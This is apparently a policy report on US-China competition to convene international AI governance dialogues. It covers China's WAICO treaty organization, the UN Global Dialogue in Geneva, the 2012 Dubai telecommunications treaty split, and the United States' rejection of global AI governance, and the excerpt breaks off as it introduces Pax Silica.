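# How US-China rivalry shapes who convenes global dialogues on AI ethics

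## What does the convener of an AI dialogue decide?

No single international forum deals with artificial intelligence (AI). Governments, UN agencies, religious bodies and research institutes all call meetings on how people should develop and use it. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of meetings held in close succession in the summer of 2026. In June, the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, had a working lunch with AI executives at Évian in France, and the United States gathered its partners in Washington to discuss supply chains for chips and minerals. In July, all 193 UN member states met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, held its own AI summit there the same week, and China hosted the World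 Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai ten days later.

The convener of an AI dialogue is the government or body that calls the meeting, invites the participants and sets the agenda. Convening power is the ability to get others to attend and to take the outcome seriously. Many governments that could host a meeting could not get their rivals to attend. The United States and China now compete to convene these dialogues, and their competition affects who takes part, what they discuss, and whether any agreement reaches the companies that build the most capable AI systems.

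### Subjects and texts

Dialogues on AI mix ethics, safety and governance, though their titles often mention only one. Ethics concerns which uses of AI are right, including questions of fairness, privacy, human dignity and responsibility for harm. Safety concerns the damage AI systems may do through malfunction, misuse or loss of human control, and how to detect the danger beforehand. Governance concerns who makes the rules and who checks that developers follow them.

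A host's choice of principles, safety or governance as the subject affects how hard agreement will be. Principles are the easiest to sign. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 survey of 84 ethics guidelines, which found that the guidelines appeared to agree on a few principles but differed widely on what they meant. Safety talks soon turn to test results and failures, which companies and armed forces prefer to keep to themselves. Governance talks raise the question of who may tell a sovereign state what to do. Guey and colleagues argue that US-China rivalry has moved towards governance, from which principles states endorse to which institutions they join.

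The texts differ in legal weight too. A treaty binds the states that consent to it, which often requires ratification after signing. A declaration is not legally binding, so a government that endorses one and later ignores it risks at most political damage. The AI summits that began in Britain in 2023 have produced declarations.

### Why the United States and China matter most

Few countries build advanced AI, according to the UN Scientific Panel, a group of 40 experts whom the General Assembly appointed in February 2026. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) estimates that the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, China had 15%, and all other countries together had 10%. These figures leave out undisclosed clusters and count machines by location, regardless of who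 owns or rents them.

China trails the United States by less in models than in hardware. American institutions produced 59 notable models that year, Chinese institutions 35 (about a third of the total) and the rest of the world 13. A safety agreement that left out either country would miss much of what it was meant to cover. Even an agreement that included both would need private companies, which produced 91% of the notable models and largely decide on safeguards and release.

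The Panel cites a UN trade agency's finding that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. A convener therefore has to win over both the US and China, which along with their companies can change how developers build AI, and the other 190 or so states, which can make a meeting look representative of the world.

### The host's choices

The convener first decides whom to invite. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) describes how Britain used the guest list at Bletchley Park in 2023. The ministerial day was attended by 27 countries, including China, and the European Union, but only some of them attended the leaders' session the next day. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says the early summits ran on two tracks, a large one that included China and a smaller one centered on American allies.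 The large track could produce only what China would accept, while the smaller one could go further but lacked the second-largest AI power.

A convener can leave out even a member of the group. The United States holds the 2026 presidency of the G20, a forum of large economies that includes South Africa. Washington has invited Poland, but not South Africa, to the leaders' summit that it will host in Miami in mid-December, according to The Rio Times' *US Drops South Africa From G20 Invites* (2026).

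In a standing organization, membership rules take the place of a guest list. Guey and colleagues coded fifteen AI bodies and instruments by whom they admit and what they emphasize. Those that screen members for shared values tend to emphasize rights and safety, while those open to every state put more emphasis on sovereignty and development. The researchers, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, scored founding documents rather than conduct, so the pattern describes what the bodies were set up to do.

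Conveners also choose whether to invite officials, private experts, or both. Diplomats call these Track 1, Track 2, and Track 1.5 talks, respectively. Officials are careful because they can commit their governments. Private experts can't make such commitments, but they can raise ideas that no ministry has approved.

The convener has a large influence on the agenda. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* finds that each summit's focus has largely matched the host country's national priorities, with no consistent theme across the series. A host can also remove topics, and Patrick (2026), citing unnamed sources in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported that Washington had stripped the G20's agenda of much of its substance. The agenda can also depend on whom the convener consults. Before the Geneva dialogue, the UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions.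 Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning training, computing power and other help for countries that lack them, while most other groups put safety first. Safety received one of the four thematic sessions, and the case for including it would have been weaker if the UN had consulted only governments.

The chair decides who speaks, when to break and when to declare consensus. Tallberg (2009) explains in *Formal leadership* that states hand over this control because bargaining among many equals tends to stall, and a chair with real powers makes success more likely. The same powers let the chair favor the outcome it prefers. The UN chose the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia to co-chair the Geneva dialogue, and neither country is a contender in the AI race.

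Whoever writes the first draft leaves everyone else to argue for changes. *Contested multilateralism* (Morse and Keohane, 2014) describes how the 1994 trade agreement on intellectual property was almost identical to a draft that the secretariat of the trade talks had offered on a take-it-or-leave-it basis. Developing countries accepted it because they would otherwise have lost the tariff cuts in the same package. An AI declaration has no tariff cuts attached, so its drafter has much less leverage over reluctant participants.

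The convener's choice of location and secretariat, the permanent staff who carry on the work between meetings, can affect whether the effort succeeds. Morse and Keohane show this with the Children's Vaccine Initiative, which five organizations set up in 1990. The World Health Organization (WHO) managed to bring the initiative under its control, then put its own vaccine programs first, restricted the initiative's dealings with industry, and announced its closure in 1999. Its successor, the vaccine alliance GAVI, started outside the WHO the following year and did much better. In AI, China has placed the headquarters of its new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. For the UN dialogue, Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) favors having a UN office coordinate and holding the dialogue at the ITU's summits, which would save money and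 draw in industry, provided that safeguards limit corporate influence.

The convener's least visible choice is how to follow up. The Geneva dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, and according to Tanner and colleagues it has no mandate to meet after that, while the Scientific Panel has a three-year term. Others therefore have one scheduled occasion to ask about promises made in Geneva. When the host changes every time, the next host may drop the subject altogether. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* raises one possible remedy, a "troika" in which the previous, current and next hosts draw up the guest list together.

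These decisions don't let a host compel anyone. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concludes that companies and civil society now take part in AI diplomacy, but that states still decide what goes on the agenda, what the text says and whether to carry it out. A state that dislikes a meeting can decline to attend, reject the text or turn to another forum.

### Going elsewhere

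Political scientists have studied that last option closely. In *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources*, Raustiala and Victor (2004) asked who owns seeds and plant genes under international law. They found the rules spread across at least five sets of agreements, on plant breeding, farming, crop research, trade and biodiversity. They called such an arrangement a regime complex, meaning several institutions that partly overlap on one issue, with none ranked above the others. A deal in one does not automatically extend to the rest or override them. They expected several consequences, including forum shopping, in which governments take an issue to whichever body is most likely to give them the result they want.

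Morse and Keohane use the term contested multilateralism for cases in which a coalition is dissatisfied with an existing institution and moves its efforts to another. The first institution has a mission and settled rules, and the rules of the second conflict with those rules or significantly modify them. The coalition may use a body that already exists, which they call regime shifting, or found a new one, which they call competitive regime creation. Germany took the second course on energy. Its government thought the International Energy Agency was too attached to fossil fuels, so it led the founding of a renewable energy agency in 2009, despite American resistance. The United States had joined the new agency by 2013.

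To challenge an institution, a dissatisfied coalition needs an outside option, somewhere else to go that would serve its interests. If it has one, the institution has good reason to give way, and often the coalition doesn't split off. It does so when its threat to leave is not credible, or when members with a veto block the change. Powerful states have outside options more often than weak ones, so a convener has most to fear from a walkout by the guests it needs most.

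Guey and colleagues read WAICO as a case of competitive regime creation. The label fits AI less well than energy, because Morse and Keohane's first condition is an established institution with settled rules, and AI had little of the kind when the summits began in 2023. Some of the new bodies may be filling a gap rather than challenging anyone's position, and that difference affects whether they can later work together.

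### Dubai, 2012

An earlier dispute over the internet shows how far a host's control of a meeting extends. In December 2012, the ITU convened a conference in Dubai to revise a 1988 treaty on international telecommunications. Almost 1,600 delegates from 151 states attended, with 1,275 proposals to consider, according to the ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai*. Mohamed Al-Ghanim, from the host country, chaired the conference.

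The delegates split over whether the treaty should cover the internet. Multistakeholder bodies, in which companies, engineers and civil society sit alongside governments, managed the internet's names and addresses, and several governments wanted more say. The American ambassador, Terry Kramer, told the conference that "Internet policy should not be determined by member states", according to Inside Global Tech's *New ITU Regulations Face En Masse Rejection* (2012).

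*US Ambassador Kramer's Remarks on the WCIT* (Tamanikaiwaimaro, 2012) reproduces the transcript of a press call in which Kramer raised five objections. He said the treaty might cover private and government networks as well as public carriers, its spam clause would invite governments to judge content, and its security clause was vague. He also objected that some states had tried to bring internet names and addresses under government control, and that an attached resolution drew the ITU into internet matters that its secretary-general had promised to leave alone.

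The chairman revised the draft several times to address such complaints. Negotiators dropped a rule that would have made the sender of internet traffic pay for its delivery, and they moved the internet clause from the binding articles to a non-binding resolution. Kramer still considered the clause part of the document. The conference also decided part of the preamble by vote, over protests from delegations that thought it gave states a new "right". On 13 December, less than a day after a draft had appeared in a night session, the United States announced that it would not sign.

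The next day 89 states signed the treaty, according to the official ITU list, including China, Russia and Brazil but also South Korea and Mexico. The number that did not sign is less certain. The ITU's *The treaty signing process explained* gives 144 states as present and accredited, which leaves 55, the figure that the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 (2012) reported. Access Now, a digital-rights group that attended the conference as an observer on Sweden's delegation, put the number of eligible states at 154, which would leave 65. Some of the states that did not sign had no objection to the text and only wanted to consult their capitals first.

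After the split, states that had not joined the 2012 treaty stayed under the 1988 one, which also governs their dealings with states that did join. The signatories had over 60% of the world's population but could not extend the new provisions to American carriers. In Morse and Keohane's terms, governments unhappy with the multistakeholder bodies had tried regime shifting. The United States could refuse without losing much because those bodies went on working without the treaty. AI has no equally established institutions, so a similar split today might leave some of the work undone.

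### Four tasks of safety coordination

Safety coordination here means that work: joint action by states on shared evidence, comparable testing, notice of incidents and agreed limits. The United Nations report describes where each stood in July 2026.

| Task | What states would do together | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared evidence about AI risks | Pool findings on what systems can do and how they fail | Government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share |
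| Comparable testing | Use methods whose results mean the same in every country | Countries have no comparable evaluation standards |
| Notice of incidents | Warn one another when a system causes serious harm or comes close | The OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology keep separate databases; EU law will require reports on high-risk systems |
| Agreed limits | Settle which capabilities or behaviors should halt a release, and what happens then | Developers set their own thresholds, without outside verification |

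By this test, a dialogue succeeds only if states afterwards share a finding, method, warning or limit that they did not share before, whatever its attendance, signatories or declaration. Countries that distrust one another can achieve some of this. In Geneva, Costa Rica proposed a "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. According to Chatham House, this would include comparable risk classes and incident reports that one country's system can pass to another's. Agreed limits are harder, because they could stop a company or country from doing something it wants to do. At the 2024 Seoul summit, governments made defining risk thresholds a next step for states, but two years later the Panel found that developers were still the ones defining them.

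## What has China built to bring governments together on AI?

In less than three years, China went from publishing a statement of principles on AI to founding a treaty organization headquartered in Shanghai. Each step required a little more commitment from participating governments, most of which came from the Global South.

### From principles to a treaty

President Xi Jinping proposed the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley Park summit. It set out China's position and bound no other government. The text, which China (2025) later submitted to the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development, gives equal weight to development and *anquan*, a Chinese word that can mean safety or security. SESEC, which follows Chinese standards policy on behalf of European standards bodies, traces WAICO to two of the initiative's principles: respect for national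 sovereignty in how countries use AI, and the development of AI as a global public good under the UN (*After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*).

The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance*, issued in July 2024, singles out safety and ethics among the new challenges and calls for AI that stays reliable, controllable and fair. That year China also sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution on capacity-building, then formed a group of states with Zambia to promote the subject. This gave China a group of developing countries to work with before it asked any of them to join a new organization, WAICO. Zambia later became a founding member, and Caixin Global reports that work on WAICO sped up after the two countries promoted capacity-building at UN headquarters in New York.

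Premier Li Qiang proposed the organization on 26 July 2025 at a conference in Shanghai, as China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reported. Before proposing a body that other governments could join, China had mostly offered them texts to support. The conference released a Global AI Governance Action Plan the same day. Xinhua's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opens with the idea that AI can be an international public good, and describes its opportunities and risks as unprecedented.

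Xi took the proposal to other leaders on 1 November 2025, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Gyeongju, South Korea. According to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), this was the first time China's top leader had raised the idea at a multilateral summit. Xi wanted members to cooperate on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. Tanner and colleagues note that the United States skipped the leaders' part of the meeting, so Xi faced no American counteroffer.

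TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* reported that no state had formally announced it would join before the signing. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed the agreement in Shanghai, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres in attendance. Eight more signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

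### The World AI Conference

The declaration, the action plan, Li's proposal and the signing all came at or around the World AI Conference, which Shanghai hosts every July. National ministries and the city government founded it in 2018 to connect companies, researchers and developers, according to Sixth Tone's *China-Proposed Global AI Organization Launched at WAIC*. Since 2024 China has held a High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance alongside it, so the trade fair is now also a diplomatic event.

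The World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai combines diplomacy with business, which gives foreign governments a practical reason to come. A minister who cares little about the wording of a declaration may still want to meet suppliers and investors. More than 1,100 companies were at the 2026 conference, according to the Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). The closing ceremony included agreements on 32 projects in Shanghai worth over 40.9 billion yuan (about $6 billion), and the organizers estimated intended purchases at a further 20 billion yuan.

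Attendance seems to have grown. The 2025 conference drew guests from 73 countries and regions, including ministerial-level officials from more than 30 countries. In 2026, 102 countries and international organizations sent official representatives, and about 80 were represented at the governance meeting. The figures aren't strictly comparable because those for 2026 include organizations. Xi's presence in 2026 also raised the event's status. TNW reported beforehand that he would open the conference in person for the first time and that few major American technology companies would appear. The conference therefore draws governments that want AI more readily than it draws the American companies that build much of it.

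### What the agreement provides

The WAICO agreement is public, and Magliveras (2026), a professor of public international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece, has gone through it article by article. Article 2 lists four purposes:

- to develop and apply AI in a human-centered way and make it available to all
- to expand international cooperation in an open, fair and non-discriminatory environment
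- to bridge the divide between countries in access to AI technologies and services
- to address AI's risks together while promoting safe, ethical and trustworthy AI

Article 3 restricts WAICO to civilian AI and gives it six functions. It is to match supply and demand among its members, cooperate on capacity-building, and align development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. It is also to encourage joint science and open-source work, promote convergence with the UN's AI process, and cooperate with other international organizations.

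WAICO has two organs, a Council that takes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council elects a chairperson at its annual plenary session, with regard to fair geographical distribution. The agreement does not define the chairperson's powers, which will presumably be set out in the rules of procedure. This omission is significant because a chair can steer a meeting towards a preferred outcome. SESEC described WAICO's leadership as still unsettled after the first 37 states had signed.

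The Council can make decisions only when two-thirds of its members are present. It aims for consensus, but if it has exhausted every effort to reach one, it can decide by a two-thirds vote of the members present and voting. With the original 29 members, the smallest valid meeting would have 20 states, and 14 of them could carry a decision if all 20 voted. Magliveras puts the number at 13, which is just short of two-thirds. With 38 members, the smallest valid meeting would have 26 states, and 18 of them could carry a decision if all 26 voted. China has no formal veto under these rules, so the other members could outvote it.

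Only three states need to ratify the WAICO agreement for it to enter into force. Magliveras sees this as a problem because the organization could start work with three members while the other signatories delay. Two members would then make a quorum, and if one abstained, the other could carry a decision alone. The low threshold guarantees an early start, but Magliveras thinks the organization's future would be in doubt if membership then failed to grow. Members can withdraw with at least a year's notice but must still pay what they owe.

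On 6 November 2026, China's legislature approved the agreement establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to the decision reproduced in Beijing Daily (*全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*, 2026). Three days later, a Foreign Ministry spokesman said China was the first country to ratify it (曹 and 孙, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026). The agreement still needed two more ratifications, and the spokesman described WAICO as still in preparation. China had secured the signatures, but the organization had not begun to operate by early November.

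Members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's, which has ten contribution classes and a further class for the least developed countries. The Council may also consider a member's level of development and ability to pay. WAICO can also accept money from other governments, international organizations, companies and individuals, and earn revenue from projects. The Council must approve outside contributions, which may not distort the organization's purposes. The agreement leaves the amounts to later financial rules, so it isn't yet clear how far WAICO will depend on China. A company could in principle help fund the organization while selling AI to its members, in which case the Council's approval would be the main safeguard.

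WAICO lies outside the UN system, but its agreement commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Chinese officials present it as support for the UN's work. Magliveras is more doubtful about how the two would fit together. The UN's own initiatives cannot produce binding rules on AI, and no one there is discussing a treaty. If WAICO did adopt binding rules, Magliveras argues, the UN could hardly leave WAICO out of its Global Dialogue. That would give WAICO's members a head start in writing the rules, but only if states with very different interests agreed to bind themselves.

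### Who joined and who stayed out

SESEC lists 37 signatories by region, counting Russia as Asian.

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30–31 July 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam | 16 |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo | 13 |
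| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica | 5 |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia | 3 |

In November the Foreign Ministry gave the number of founding members as 38, as 曹 and 孙 reported, without naming the additional state. The ministry now applied that title to all 38, though it had first belonged to the 29 states at the ceremony.

African states make up a larger share of WAICO's signatories than of the UN's membership, but most have not signed. Ten of the 29 founders were African, or 34%, compared with 28% of UN members. Counting later signatories, three of them African, the share is 35%. However, 41 of the continent's 54 states are not on the list, including Nigeria and Egypt. Tanner and colleagues summarize a closed discussion on 23 July, a week after the signing, in which speakers said that WAICO had "few African participants". That claim is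 more defensible if they meant that most African states had not signed than if they meant Africa's share of the signatories.

The same speakers said that WAICO had few high-level signatories. Deputy prime ministers signed for Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan, and South Africa sent its science minister, as BRICS Africa Channel reported. These officials are senior, but no head of government is named among them. The later group was more junior, with ministers signing for Brunei and Togo and ambassadors or a chargé d'affaires signing for the other six.

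Most members are middle-income or poor countries. By the World Bank's classification of July 2025, Russia and Oman were the only high-income economies among the founders, and Brunei is the only one among the eight that joined later. When the founders signed, the UN counted eight of them as least developed countries: Cambodia, Ethiopia, Laos, Lesotho, Mozambique, Myanmar, Senegal and Zambia. A Chinese estimate that SESEC cites gives the 37 members nearly half of the world's population, but their populations add up to about two-fifths, and China alone accounts for more than a third of that.

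Only five of the eleven members of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian regional association, signed on 16 July, although Magliveras counts most members among the original signatories. Vietnam and Brunei signed later, bringing the total to seven. Thailand's prime minister spoke at the conference, but Thailand, Singapore and the Philippines are not on the list of signatories.

None of the 37 signatories belongs to the G7 or the European Union, and South Korea didn't sign. India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates didn't sign either, though all three belong to BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes China and Russia. Their absence counts against the suggestion, which Magliveras reports, that WAICO is an offshoot of BRICS. India's absence also weakens China's claim to speak for the Global South, because India has the population and technology industry to make that claim itself.

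European governments have other rules to follow. The EU has its own AI Act and ratified the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights in May 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Those commitments don't legally prevent a country from joining WAICO. Georgia signed the convention in 2024 and the WAICO agreement in 2026.

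For safety, the most important absence is that of the United States, which has most of the computing power in the largest known clusters.

### What China offers

Xi opened the conference on 17 July 2026, the day after the signing. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that his speech presented WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South. Xi described AI as a new engine of economic growth that is moving from the digital world into the physical one, and called for a governance framework based on consensus. He also said that China would improve its laws, standards and ethical guidelines to keep AI reliable and controllable. Other states have no obvious way to check this promise about domestic policy.

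China's offers to other countries were more specific. They include 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years and an AI weather-warning system, Mazu, in 30 nations, according to Caixin Global. China will also set up AI application centers with regional groups, including ASEAN, the African Union, the Arab League and the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning ministry, added a collection of successful AI applications from more than 20 countries and an action plan for cooperation in eight areas, including computing and open ecosystems.

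The training offer of 1,000 places a year is modest, since it would mean fewer than ten for each country if China spread them evenly over the developing world. That could still matter to a small ministry with no AI specialists, but it will not create a national industry. Some governments asked for other things. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, wanted broader access to advanced models and computing power. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, proposed hosting WAICO's regional office for Central Asia. None of the pledges Caixin Global lists includes a specific amount of computing power, which is what many countries lack most.

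Open models may be more useful to these countries than anything in the speech. Others can download an open model, run it on their own machines and adapt it. At the UN dialogue in Geneva earlier that month, according to TNW, China presented its low-cost open models as a public good that could reduce inequality between countries. In a discussion summarized by Tanner and colleagues, participants suggested that Chinese help with capacity-building has come more through such releases than through diplomatic commitments.

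But that help does not depend on WAICO, because any country can download an open model, including those that refused to sign. Companies also release these models largely for commercial reasons, and the same participants saw commercial pressure moving Chinese developers towards a mixed approach with staged releases. If companies decide to keep their best models closed, nothing in the agreement, as Magliveras describes it, would oblige them to share.

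### The case for WAICO and the objections

China justifies its effort by pointing to the 118 countries that take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. It presents WAICO as the opposite of exclusive clubs such as the G7, which choose their members. The agreement partly supports this. Membership is open to all states without criteria, but the Council must approve each application. Lesotho will have the same vote as China. SESEC calls WAICO a developing-country counterpart to the Global Partnership on AI, which works under the OECD's principles.

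The main objection is that equal votes will not prevent China from gaining the influence it wants. According to TNW, an Asian diplomat told Reuters that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries" and had already made inroads in Southeast Asia through capacity-building. China proposed WAICO, will host its headquarters, and has far more AI expertise than nearly all the other members. SESEC compares the pattern with the Belt and Road Initiative, China's program of infrastructure projects abroad, and asks whether WAICO will lead to real pluralism or to the adoption of Chinese-led standards in practice.

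Standards are the most plausible route. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists harmonizing them first among WAICO's main functions. The RCC is a regional communications body to which six of WAICO's founders belong. If the Council adopted a technical standard that Chinese companies already meet, members could choose to write it into their purchasing rules. Those that did would find Chinese products easier to buy, and American or European suppliers would have to adapt or lose sales.

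Defenders of WAICO can argue that countries without an AI industry will use foreign standards anyway, and that WAICO at least gives them a vote on those standards. That is reasonable, but a vote does little for a government with nobody qualified to judge the draft, so the training places are important even if there are few of them. They would help more if members could also send people to train elsewhere, so that not all of their experts had learned the subject from the country that proposed the standard.

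A second objection, raised by speakers in the July discussion, is that WAICO is "more of an optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. The figures come from Xi's speech and not from the agreement, so members could not invoke the treaty if China trained 2,000 people instead of 5,000. But states that join accept annual dues and a formal procedure for decisions, which is more than a summit declaration requires. The speakers were also judging WAICO one week after its founding. The number of signatories that ratify and the budget the Council adopts will be better evidence of its substance than the ceremony.

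China also has a stake in WAICO's success. Xi promoted the organization in person at two international meetings, and it would embarrass China if few of the 38 signatories ratified. This gives smaller members some bargaining power while WAICO still needs their ratification. For example, they could ratify only in return for access to computing power or a secretariat with staff from several regions.

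### How much of the program concerns safety?

Most of what China has built concerns development. Every text from 2023 onwards mentions safety, usually on equal terms with development, but the practical work is mainly about access and use. One of the four purposes in the WAICO agreement concerns risk. Safety is not among the three priorities SESEC names for the organization's work, which are capacity-building, matching supply with demand, and support for the UN. Xi's numerical pledges were for training and weather warnings. The planning ministry's eight areas of cooperation do include security governance.

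This emphasis on capacity-building reflects the priority governments gave it in the UN's consultation before the Geneva dialogue. A convener that wants many developing countries to join has good reason to start there, and a government that has never run an advanced model can do little about the risks of such models. Capacity-building can also contribute to safety later if the people it trains learn to test AI systems as well as use them.

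WAICO has little in place so far for the four tasks of safety coordination. The functions that Magliveras describes include sharing best practices, which could extend to evidence about risks, and aligning technical standards, which could produce comparable tests. They do not include a procedure for reporting incidents or limits on dangerous capabilities. China has started work on shared model evaluation elsewhere, through an initiative that one of its research academies launched at the ITU's summit in Geneva.

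It is unclear whether China would want WAICO to do more. The participants whose views Tanner and colleagues summarize noted that Chinese AI law uses the same categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk as the international safety reports. They disagreed about whether officials in Beijing would take catastrophic risk seriously before seeing evidence of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work). Some thought recent American actions and new models had already begun to change officials' minds.

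The agreement allows the Council to create subsidiary bodies and working groups and to admit non-member states as observers. The Council could therefore set up a group on testing or incidents and invite American officials to attend without amending the text. Covering military AI would require an amendment, because Article 3 limits the organization to civilian uses.

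## How does the United States convene, and what does it refuse to join?

The United States has founded no treaty organization comparable to WAICO, and its officials have repeatedly said they don't want one. Before 2025, it mostly convened governments around shared principles, but since then it has used nonbinding declarations to gather them around supply chains and American technology.

### From principles to exports

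Under President Joe Biden, the United States sponsored the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI. The March 2024 resolution called for safe, secure and trustworthy systems. More than 120 states, including China, co-sponsored it, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote. The US government also set up an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models, and in November 2024 it hosted the first meeting of an international network of such institutes, in San Francisco.

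Alongside its principles, the Biden administration issued a "diffusion framework" in January 2025 that sorted countries into tiers for access to advanced American chips. President Donald Trump scrapped it a few months later. Michael Kratsios directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and has presented much of the Trump administration's case on AI abroad. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), he objected that the framework had put partners such as India in a second tier.

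The administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. Two weeks later, Kratsios told Asia-Pacific ministers that the plan would make America "the global partner of choice" in AI (*Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting*, 2025). CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* singles out one item in the plan, headed "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies". It says that the UN, the OECD, the G7, the ITU and others have promoted burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It directs the State and Commerce Departments to use America's position in these bodies to argue for different rules, which they can do only if American officials attend.

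### The rejection of global governance

At the UN Security Council in September 2025, Kratsios said the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. He was objecting to international control whatever the rules were, which went further than the Action Plan's objections to particular rules and to China's influence on them. He also called existential risk, the danger that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently end its control over its future, an "ideological fixation", according to CSIS. The Stimson Center noted the change of tone from earlier American statements.

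The United States repeated the position in a statement to the General Assembly's disarmament committee that year. It called efforts to control AI through the UN or other global bodies "counterproductive" and said that governance must respect national sovereignty, but it offered to work with other countries to foster innovation.

In New Delhi in February 2026, Kratsios told the governments at the AI summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI". He said too many forums had "a general atmosphere of fear", including the UN's Global Dialogue, whose first session in Geneva was five months away. But he also said people would not trust AI without policies to protect them, and that the administration wanted Congress to pass a national framework covering children, intellectual property and other subjects.

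Trump took up the theme in front of Xi at the APEC summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, but news agencies differ on what he opposed. Castillo and Kurtenbach (2026), in *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*, report that he opposed "globalist" efforts to regulate AI. Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) uses the same adjective in Turkish. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on White House pool reports, says he opposed "any form of robust regulation". The "globalist" wording repeats what Kratsios had said about international bodies, while the IANS wording would also cover strong laws passed by Congress. The IANS and Anadolu accounts differ less than they first appear to, because in both Trump went on to oppose anything that would control or stifle the technology.

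Trump also said that AI, which he calls "super intelligence", had "some bad elements" that people had to manage very carefully. He did not say who should manage them, and IANS found no new order or proposal in the excerpts.

### What the United States has left

Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) notes that the administration has withdrawn from several multilateral organizations. The best-known ones deal mainly with other subjects, but some have worked on AI. In July 2025, the day before the Action Plan appeared, the State Department announced that the United States would leave UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, at the end of December 2026. UNESCO's members had adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. In January 2026, the United States also left the World Health Organization, which has published guidance on AI in medicine.

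That same month Trump ordered the government to withdraw from 66 more organizations. Two of them touch on AI: the Freedom Online Coalition, in which governments work together on human rights online, and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries build cybersecurity skills. The list also included the renewable energy agency that Germany had promoted and the United States had first resisted, then joined. The list did not include the ITU or the OECD, where much of the technical work on AI standards and incident reporting takes place.

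More often, the United States has stayed in a forum and rejected what it produced. It refused to sign the Paris summit's statement in 2025 and voted against the UN Scientific Panel. It attended the Geneva dialogue, but at working level. Tanner and colleagues report that a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, spoke there about adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty.

The United States has also signed one broad text, the New Delhi summit's declaration. About 90 countries and international organizations endorsed it, including China, the EU and every member of the G7. The declaration is mostly about spreading AI's benefits, and it refers to "voluntary" and "non-binding" frameworks. Brookings infers from the American signature that the administration may accept soft commitments while opposing binding rules and new institutions. That fits the record so far, but signing one text about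 spreading AI's benefits does not show that Washington would sign one about safety.

### What Pax Silica members sign

The administration's main coalition is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025. Officials presented it as a way to unite the countries home to the world's most advanced technology companies, according to The National (2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that the State Department always meant it to be more about AI than chips, although Indian media took it for a semiconductor coalition.

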